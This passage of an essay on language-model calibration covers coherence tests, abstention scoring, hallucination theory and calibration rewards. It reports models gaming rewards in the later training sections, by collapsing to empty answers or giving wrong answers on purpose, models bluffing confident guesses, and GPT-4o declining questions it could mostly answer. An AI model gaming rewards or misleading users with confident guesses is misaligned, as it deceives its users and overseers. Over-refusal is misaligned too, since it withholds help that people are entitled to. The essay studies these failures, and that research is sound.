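| 70% heads, 60% tails | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 55% heads, 45% tails | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 70% heads, 30% tails | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The second set beats the first whether the coin lands heads or tails, but it doesn't match the known chance of heads, and neither does any other set that beats the first in both cases. The third set matches the evidence but does worse than the first if the coin lands tails. In *Accuracy and Evidence*, Pettigrew (2013) considers treating the need to match the evidence as a "side constraint" on the choice of credences. If this constraint fixes the credence in heads at 70%, no permitted set beats the first in both cases, and the argument can't show that the first set is irrational.

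The obvious reply is that the first set doesn't match the evidence either, because anyone who knows that heads has a 70% chance can work out that tails has a 30% chance. The example depends on treating evidence about heads as irrelevant to tails.

Pettigrew also has a stronger principle, which rules out a set of credences if, under every chance compatible with the evidence, some suitable alternative has a lower expected loss. With a 70% chance of heads, the expected losses of the three sets are 0.51, 0.465 and 0.42, so the third is best. Accuracy and evidence then favour the same credences, but only for people who defer to chances. Pettigrew concedes that he has no answer for a sceptic who asks why anyone should defer to them.

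Two other objections matter less for language models. The first imagines a mind-reader who makes a claim true if you give it a probability of 80% and its denial 10%, and otherwise makes your credences inaccurate. Becoming coherent would then make you less accurate. Joyce and Pettigrew accept this and restrict the argument to cases where your credences don't affect the facts. Most questions people ask a chatbot are of this kind.

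The other objection involves comparing sets of probabilities that cover different claims. A speaker who gives a 50% probability of rain and no probability of its absence has a total Brier loss of 0.25, while one who gives 50% to both has a loss of 0.5. Averaging the losses doesn't solve this, because a speaker could then get a perfect score by expressing certainty in one obvious truth. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the questions in advance and requiring an answer to each.

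### Testing models for contradictions

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested whether a single coherent set of probabilities could explain a model's confidence in related answers. The main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that reasons before answering. The researchers took 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA and 1,500 two-step questions from MuSiQue, and sampled 16 answers to each.

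They measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by asking it whether its answer was true or false and comparing the probabilities of those two words, and by counting how many of the 16 answers agreed.

The normalisation test adds up the model's confidence in all the different answers it gave to a question. At most one of them can be right, so the total should never be more than 1. It should be exactly 1 if the sampled answers are the only possibilities, which is how the test treats them. The conjunction test uses questions such as "Which river runs through the city where Marie Curie was born?" If the model is 90% sure that she was born in Warsaw, and 80% sure of its answer when asked which river runs through Warsaw, it should be about 72% sure (0.9 × 0.8) of its answer to the whole question.

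| Average result | Stated number | "True" or "False" | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the total from 1 | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0 |
| Distance from the product | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Calibration error | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Agreement passes the normalisation test automatically, because the shares of the samples always add up to 1. The other two methods fail badly because they nearly always give extreme values. If a model gives six different answers in 16 attempts and assigns each a probability close to 1, those probabilities add up to about 6.

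The same extreme values make the stated numbers look good on the conjunction test, since 1 × 1 = 1. A model that gave 100% for every claim would pass that test, and its stated confidence would stay the same however the question was worded. Like a constant guess, this requires no information about the individual questions.

In the entailment test, the model should be no more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step when given the answer to the first. Matta and colleagues found that the model broke this rule on 31.0% of questions when they measured confidence by agreement among samples. They report a rate of 4.9% for estimates near the extremes and again attribute it to the lack of variation.

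The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence. A model that is 90% sure Curie was born in Paris and certain that the Seine runs through Paris should be at least 90% sure that the answer to the whole question is the Seine. If someone then tells it that the city is Warsaw, it might be only 50% sure of the river. These probabilities break the rule, but a coherent model that is wrong about Curie could hold them. A correct answer to the whole question guarantees a correct answer to the second step only if the first step's answer is Warsaw, and the model may not believe that. The conjunction test has the same flaw.

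Chance may explain some of the other violations. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer's share of 16 samples will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so two questions that deserve equal confidence can easily come out in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues argue that chance isn't responsible, because drawing more samples increased the differences between reworded versions of the same question. But that result is about rewording, and drawing more samples could affect entailment violations differently.

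The reported entailment violation rates for five other models range from 14% to 40%. The margins of error are too large to rank the models reliably. Asking one of them, Llama 3 8B, to think step by step reduced its average error on the conjunction test from 0.24 to 0.14, so some of the inconsistency seems avoidable.

Li, He and Li (2026) carried out a cleaner test in September, described in *Beyond Calibration*. They tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that answers set questions with probabilities instead of text, on 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. Each item had three possible labels, such as "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive", and the instructions stated that exactly one applied. For each label, they asked Jev whether that label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. They also asked which of the three applied. The laws of probability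 determine how these answers should relate to one another, even if the model is wrong about the item.

Jev's probabilities for a label and its denial should add up to 1, but their total was off by 0.064 on average. Random variation between repeated requests would account for only about 0.013. When Li and colleagues used the probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B's first token, the error was 0.293, and when they asked the model to state probabilities, it was 0.122. The first-token probabilities for a claim and its denial tended to total less than 1 and the stated ones more than 1, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how researchers extract the probabilities.

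Li and colleagues also checked whether Jev looked coherent only because its answers were close to 0% or 100%. When they compared only cases where Jev and Qwen's first-token method gave a label similar probabilities, Jev's error was 0.028 and the first-token method's was 0.257, so extreme probabilities don't explain the difference.

Jev did worse with three labels than with a claim and its denial. Its probabilities for the three labels, requested separately, added up to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. People tend to make the same mistake when they judge three or more possibilities one at a time.

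The guaranteed loss in accuracy is usually small. By the formula e²/2, errors on denials add an average of at least 0.002 per pair to Jev's loss and at least 0.043 to that of Qwen's first-token method. By comparison, even a coherent and well-calibrated model that gives a claim 80% and its denial 20% has an expected loss of 0.32 on the pair. The more serious problem is that decisions can depend on how a question is worded. Qwen's first-token method rejected both a claim and its denial in 196 of 480 pairs. A program that used these answers to decide whether to flag a document could reach opposite decisions depending on which question its designer chose.

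These results don't establish how coherent the leading models are. Li and colleagues tested Qwen with its reasoning switched off, and they cite an earlier study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial almost always added up to 1.

### One believer or many?

If one forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and another gives dry weather 60%, they disagree, but neither is incoherent. Someone might argue that a model's answers in separate conversations can likewise conflict without making the model incoherent. Matta and colleagues reply that a person must still follow the laws of probability when asked about "rain" in one conversation and "rain and cold" in another.

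The comparison with a person isn't exact. A person normally remembers their opinions from one conversation to the next, whereas a language model without a memory feature starts each one with the same parameters. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's apparent beliefs can change even while it reasons about a single case. In each run of the normalisation test, the model gave an answer and then stated its confidence in that answer. Sixteen runs with near certainty in their own answers seem more like sixteen overconfident people than one person who is nearly certain of several incompatible answers.

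Separate conversations may also contain different evidence, which can justify a coherent believer in changing their credences, but it doesn't account for every difference. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that adding an irrelevant passage to science questions reduced GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 85% to 71%. A coherent believer who recognised the passage as irrelevant would not have changed their confidence.

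To test whether separate requests caused Jev's incoherence, Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item together. The average error for a claim and its denial was still 0.064. This rules out separate requests as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that Jev processed the questions jointly. Sending them together changed Jev's answers no more than repeating a request did, so Jev may process each question independently even when they arrive together. TypeSafe hasn't published enough about Jev's design to tell.

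If a person asks for the probability of rain in one chat and of dry weather in another, and relies on an answer of 60% for both, their total Brier loss will be 0.52 whether or not it rains. The loss is the same whether or not the answers came from one believer, so evaluators have a good reason to compare answers across conversations.

Whether the model is to blame for a contradiction depends on whether it had access to both answers. If it gives a claim and its denial 60% each in the same reply, it had both numbers and could have corrected them. When the numbers come from two separate conversations, neither run had access to the other's answer, so the fault lies in the policy that produced both. The developer is much better placed to find that fault than either run was.

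## Comparing an answer with declining to answer

In an 1896 essay, the American philosopher William James argued that people have two aims in forming beliefs, to gain truth and to avoid error. These aims can conflict, since someone who believed everything they heard would gain many truths along with many errors, while someone who believed nothing would avoid every error but learn nothing. James thought that evidence alone couldn't settle how to weigh the two aims. He objected to the mathematician William Clifford's claim that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, which he thought showed too much fear of being wrong.

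Percentage accuracy favors guessing over saying "I don't know", because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. Suppose a language model can correctly answer six questions in a ten-question test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other four correctly. If it abstains on those four, it scores 60%. If it guesses, its expected score rises to 70%, but it also gives the user three false answers on average, which the score doesn't penalize.

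The usual remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If the model has a credence of c that its answer is right, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c)L

This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, when c is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

The confidence threshold is t, which equals 3/4 when L = 3. If a model assigns its answer a 60% probability of being correct, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. With L = 1, the expected score is 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

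| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 |

The penalty L is the ratio of the harm a wrong answer does to the good a right answer does, both measured against giving no answer. Some four-option multiple-choice exams set L = 1/3, so that random guessing earns zero points on average.

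### Facts that appear only once

Models often guess even when users don't want them to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong.

The same four researchers, three of them then at OpenAI, published a fuller account in *Nature* in April 2026. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace such errors to two causes. One is the way models first learn from text, and the other is the way people grade them afterwards. (A "hallucination" here is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.)

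In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can make false statements even if it has read only true ones. Their proof compares the task of writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the source of the training text and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Let V be the number of possible valid statements and E the number of possible errors. We can use the model to sort the items by accepting a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/E. Then

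rate of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of items sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

For birthdays, V/E is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the training source and the model produce statements above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions if δ were large.

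The factor of 2 comes from considering the two ways of sorting an item wrongly. If the sorter accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/E, more than twice the error's share of the test. If the sorter rejects valid statements, a small δ means the model writes statements below the cut-off about as often as they occur in the training source. Few of these can be valid, because there are few valid statements and each one below the cut-off has a tiny probability, so the rest must be errors.

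A pretrained model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will write false ones. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and eight were the only one of their species, the next bird has about an 8% chance of belonging to an unrecorded species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of new questions from the same source will be about birthdays the model has never seen.

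The exact result applies to facts that follow no pattern. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With s = 0.20, m = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With a million examples, the lower bound falls to 0.08. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about s, so the lower bound is nearly the best possible when N is large.

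The theorem doesn't show that a finished chatbot has to make things up, because it assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that user questions resemble the training text. It also depends on δ being small, which later training can change. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text very poorly and has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that a finished model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Its stated probabilities can still be well calibrated, since a model can decline to name a date and still correctly say that any particular guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

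Rare facts are only part of the explanation. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, as the theorem suggests, but they have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones tend to be mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models represent such information badly. Their clearest example is an old kind of program that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

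### How popular tests grade "I don't know"

Developers have many ways to reduce these errors after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to use them, because the scores they compete on reward guessing. If a test gives no credit for abstaining, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten evaluations that featured in prominent leaderboards in mid-2025, including tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply that contains a hallucination.

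Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten, also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave every answer 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero if all its answers were wrong, and the highest possible error if they were all right.

Which of two OpenAI models ranks higher on SimpleQA depends on whether wrong answers lose points. On the benchmark's 4,326 questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. Of the questions each model answered, GPT-5-mini got 43% right and o4-mini got 21%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini first.

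### Stating the penalty in the question

Examiners have penalised errors for decades. Kalai and colleagues' new proposal is to tell the model the penalty as part of the question, which they call an "open rubric". The instructions might say that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. For an ordinary accuracy test, they would tell the model to make its best guess. A model can then guess in an exam and be careful elsewhere, as people do, without having to work out how serious the examiner thinks a mistake is.

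When both small models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's fell to 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose, to 76.7%. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only six, which suggests that its earlier abstentions had been well judged, since fewer than one in ten of the answers it withheld would have been right.

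The main experiment used four leading models of the time to test whether a simple method of reducing hallucinations would look worthwhile under different scoring systems. In this method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the model gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the average score without this check and then with it.

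| Scoring | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, not stated | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| L = 1, not stated | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Accuracy, stated | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| L = 1, stated | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced every model's accuracy, shown in the first row, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But subtracting the second row from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. For each right answer these two models lost, they avoided two to four wrong ones.

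The check improved every score when the scoring was stated. In the third row, however, the improvement came from a different method. Abstaining makes no sense when the instructions are to guess, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. A developer could have done that under ordinary accuracy scoring too. The second row shows that a penalty makes the original check worthwhile even if the model isn't told about the penalty.

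The best evidence for telling models the scoring rules comes from how they behaved without the check. Telling Grok 4 about the penalty raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, which means that much of its apparent knowledge gap with GPT-5 and Grok 4 was due to caution.

Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough, however. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. This is a useful test of overconfidence because it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

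### One probability for every threshold

A model that must either answer or abstain needs a confidence threshold for answering, and the right threshold differs between users. If it states a probability instead, users can apply their own thresholds. Averaging the score for answering or abstaining over all thresholds should recover the Brier loss, since that loss weights every threshold equally.

For this calculation, it helps to reward abstention instead of penalising errors. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. For any single threshold, this leads to the same decisions as a penalty of L. (Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L.)

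Suppose a model gives an answer and says it is right with probability p, and the users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share p of the users have thresholds below the stated probability, so they use the answer and earn its truth value, v. The other 1 − p ignore it and each earn their own threshold. Those thresholds run from p to 1, so their average is (1 + p)/2. The average score over everyone is therefore

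pv + (1 − p)(1 + p)/2 = pv + (1 − p²)/2

Because v is either 0 or 1, v² is the same as v, and we can rewrite this as

½[1 + v − (p − v)²]

The stated probability affects only the last term, the Brier loss, so a model that minimises its Brier loss maximises the average score of these users. For example, an answer given at 60% earns them an average of 0.92 if it is right and 0.32 if it is wrong.

This depends on rewarding abstention. If we instead average the version that penalizes wrong answers, a stated probability p scores p when the answer is right and p + ln(1 − p) when it is wrong. That score is also strictly proper, but it gives an infinite penalty for a wrong answer at 100%. The version that rewards abstention keeps the gap between a right answer and a wrong one the same for every user, while the version with penalties fixes the gap between a right answer and no answer. Users with very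 high thresholds therefore have enormous losses from wrong answers under the second version, and they dominate the average.

An answer with a stated probability can serve people who need different levels of certainty. Suppose a model is 60% sure of a fact about a medicine. A quiz player who faces no penalty for a wrong answer would want the model's best guess, while a pharmacist who needs to be 95% sure should look the fact up. Declining to answer deprives the quiz player of a 60% chance of a point, and answering without the probability may mislead the pharmacist.

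Giving an answer with a stated probability only works if the probability is roughly calibrated and people pay attention to it. Kalai and colleagues think it may often be better to withhold an answer than to attach a low probability to it, particularly for users who disregard such warnings.

### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, presented one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions and reports three measures:

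Accuracy = right answers / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The net score is the penalty system with L = 1, so it rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, counting only the questions it didn't get right.

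Because accuracy and the hallucination rate measure different things, the same model can have the highest figure for both. Suppose a bold model and a cautious one each face 100 questions:

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 36 | 10 |
| Declined | 4 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 20% |
| Net score | 24 | 40 |
| Total with L = 3 | −48 | 20 |

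The bold model gives more correct answers, whether through knowledge or guessing, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one instead of declining. It scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.38.

Two of Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern on the older set of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also had a higher hallucination rate, 72.6% against 63.6%. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 23.8% of all the questions wrong and Fable 5 about 22.0%. Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net scores were equal. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 would have been ahead, though both scores would have been slightly below zero.

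A model can be more accurate without guessing more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher.

On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67) at its highest reasoning setting. The same model at lower settings ranks second and third on both measures. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test a year earlier, the best net score was just above zero, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The questions have since become harder, so the improvement is real and large.

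A net score of 67 with 79% accuracy means that Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong. About 87% of its complete answers were therefore right, which is the figure that matters to someone who has just received one. Its hallucination rate is more than half, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the 21% of questions it didn't get right. People could easily misread it as the share of all the model's answers that are false.

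Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is evidently a tiny model, with about 1.7 billion parameters, and it presumably does so well by declining most questions. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the hallucination rate is only informative alongside accuracy.

Combining accuracy and the hallucination rate into one score can penalize a model for a right answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall ranking of models gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 90. These two components contribute 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If the model then answers one of the declined questions correctly,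 the accuracy component rises by 0.01 points. But the 120 errors are now out of 209 questions it didn't get right, instead of 210, so the other component falls by 0.014 points and the total drops. A right answer should never lower a model's score. Using the net score in the overall ranking would be a simple fix, since it doesn't have this flaw.

### What makes a model decline

A penalty can improve a model's choices only if something in the model tracks how likely its answer is to be right and affects whether it answers. Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues provide good evidence of such a link. The confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o in a round where it had to answer was the best predictor of which questions it declined in the next round. Its effect was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely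 to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%, although it had not been given a threshold.

Their changes to Gemma 3 27B's internal activity also had a large effect on how often it declined to answer. At the strongest settings, the model declined 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from moving confidence between the answers and the option of declining, and about a quarter from a change in how the model used its confidence. This split is less certain than the overall effect, because the changes may have acted partly on a tendency to decline.

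In all four models, the model's stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, even after allowing for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. So a model may decline because of something like doubt, which isn't a very good guide to whether it is wrong. In Gemma, the internal activity just before the answer distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Pushing the model towards low confidence made it decline far more often, but the answers it still gave were right only 59% of the time, compared with 54% at the high-confidence extreme.

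Kumaran and colleagues then told the models what confidence threshold to use. The models declined more as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it closely. At a threshold of about 46%, GPT-4o should nearly always have answered when it was 80% confident, but it declined about half the time. This may be partly because declining, in this version, meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which is more attractive than saying "I don't know".

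The wording of the instructions also mattered a lot. Under the original wording, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. A test that states a penalty may therefore partly measure whether a model responds to that particular wording, so evaluators would do well to try several wordings.

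### Declining too often

A model that declines to answer can also withhold correct answers. When GPT-4o had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could decline, it declined 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, declining reduced its score from 27.4 to 16.6 points per 100 questions. Declining would have raised the score only if the penalty were above about 1.5 points.

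The instructions were partly responsible. They warned that some questions might have no correct answer, which was untrue, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". But the result still shows that a low number of errors can be a bad sign. GPT-5-mini's refusals on SimpleQA prevented about nine wrong answers for every right one, while GPT-4o's refusals prevented more right answers than wrong ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and a blind guess at a name or date almost never is. An evaluator can tell whether refusals prevent more wrong answers than right ones only by making the model answer the questions it declined.

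A model that is unsure can also give a less specific answer. A model asked for someone's birthday might have only 5% credence in 30 September but 90% credence in "autumn". Kalai and colleagues note that tests that require a precise date encourage bluffing. If the only possible scores are correct, wrong and no answer, "autumn" counts as either wrong or no answer, even though it might be useful to a person planning a party.

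Giving models more knowledge and better search tools would reduce the number of hard choices between answering and declining, but would not eliminate them. Some questions have no answer that anyone can find, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. A model that has to guess on those questions will always make things up.

### Who should set the penalty

No fact about a question determines how bad a wrong answer would be. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the number of people a lift can carry. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits that ranking, but the size of the penalty can determine which of two models is better, as it does for the bold and cautious models.

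An evaluator can solve this problem by stating the penalty in the question, and can try several penalties to see how well a model adjusts. This doesn't help with a chatbot, because people rarely tell it how sure it needs to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without stated penalties are closer to ordinary use in this respect. They suggest that such tests could use penalties suited to each question and check whether a model can recognise for itself when a mistake would be serious, though they expect the harms to be hard to assess.

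The user usually has the best claim to decide whether an uncertain answer is worth giving, since they know what it is for and suffer if it is wrong. A developer still has to choose what the model does when the user states no preference. The best default is probably to give the answer and say honestly how likely it is to be right, and to decline only when that probability is too low for almost anyone to find the answer useful. Users who want bolder or more careful answers could then ask for them.

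This reasoning is weaker when a mistake would harm people other than the user. A building manager who asks a chatbot how many people a lift can carry may be happy with an answer that is 80% likely to be right, but the passengers might not be. In such cases a developer or regulator has good reason to set a minimum threshold that the user can raise but not lower.

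## Training models on accuracy scores

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each question, a grading program gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Models that reason before answering have mostly learned from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

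This reward doesn't encourage a model to report doubt. Like percentage accuracy on a test, it gives credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know", and the credit for a guess is the same whether the model states 10% or 100% confidence in it.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages. The trained model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier loss of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% confidence for every answer would get the same figures.

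*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, the MIT EECS department's account of the work, reports that ordinary training made calibration worse, but the evidence is mixed. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 before training as the model got more answers right. On six other sets of questions, it rose from 0.40 to 0.46 with little change in accuracy. When Damani and colleagues started from two other models, the error on those six sets hardly changed. Rewarding correct answers clearly doesn't fix overconfidence, though it may not always be the cause.

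### Being wrong on purpose

An alternative is to reward a low Brier loss. Because that loss is strictly proper, a model would do best to state its credence in whatever answer it had given. But it would have no reason to choose an answer that is likely to be correct. If it is 60% sure that Marie Curie was born in 1867 and says so, its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead says that she was born in 1492 and gives that answer a probability of 0%, its loss is zero, because the answer is wrong and the stated probability reflects that.

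Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained for correctness and trained it further with the Brier reward alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. It wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect scores on Brier loss and calibration error.

Applying the reward only to the text that came after the answer avoided this collapse. Accuracy was then 62.0% and calibration error 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. The model had mostly learned to be less confident about everything.

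### Rewarding the answer and the probability together

The method that Damani and colleagues propose, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the two rewards together:

reward = v − (p − v)²

A model with credence c in its answer expects to earn c from the first term. Its expected Brier loss is (p − c)² + c(1 − c), so its expected reward is

c − (p − c)² − c(1 − c) = c² − (p − c)²

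Stating p = c makes the last term zero and leaves an expected score of c². Since c² increases with c, the model should also choose the answer with the highest credence. If its credence is 0.6 in 1867 and 0.3 in 1868, its expected score is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. Answering 1492 with 0% confidence scores 0.

With log loss, the same sum can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest report. The expected reward for an honest report is then c + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c). At c = 0.2 this is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence still earns 0.

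| Expected reward for an honest report | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Minus Brier loss only | 0 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 0 | −0.30 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

Under the last reward, a model does better to be wrong on purpose unless it is at least 65% sure of its best answer.

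Damani and colleagues prove a general theorem that agrees with these figures. Suppose a right answer earns λ points before the scoring rule's loss is subtracted. Then a likelier answer never has a lower expected reward, provided that for every stated probability p

(loss if true) − (loss if false) ≤ λ

For Brier loss, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p). This is ln 4, or about 1.39, at p = 0.2, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. So no fixed bonus for being right is always enough, although a bonus of 5 would be too small only for answers less than 0.7% likely to be right.

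*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer depends on the stated probability. It also shows that the Brier loss must not count for more than the correctness reward. If the loss counts twice as much, a model that honestly reports a credence of 0.25 has an expected reward of −0.125, so it should again give up.

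The trouble with log loss is its enormous penalty for a right answer that the model called improbable. A model can avoid the risk of that penalty by making sure its answer is wrong. An infinite penalty is not in itself the problem, since Tan and colleagues approve of the score that results from averaging penalties for wrong answers over all confidence thresholds, and that score also has an infinite penalty, for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

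These proofs describe the best possible behaviour under a reward, but training may not produce it. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown mix of five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With log loss in the reward, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time. With Brier loss, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with log loss didn't resort to invalid answers. It was only slightly less accurate than the one trained with Brier loss (59.5% against 62.1%) and slightly less well calibrated. But Tan and colleagues found models gaming such rewards on practical question sets by selectively giving wrong answers.

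### Results with the combined reward

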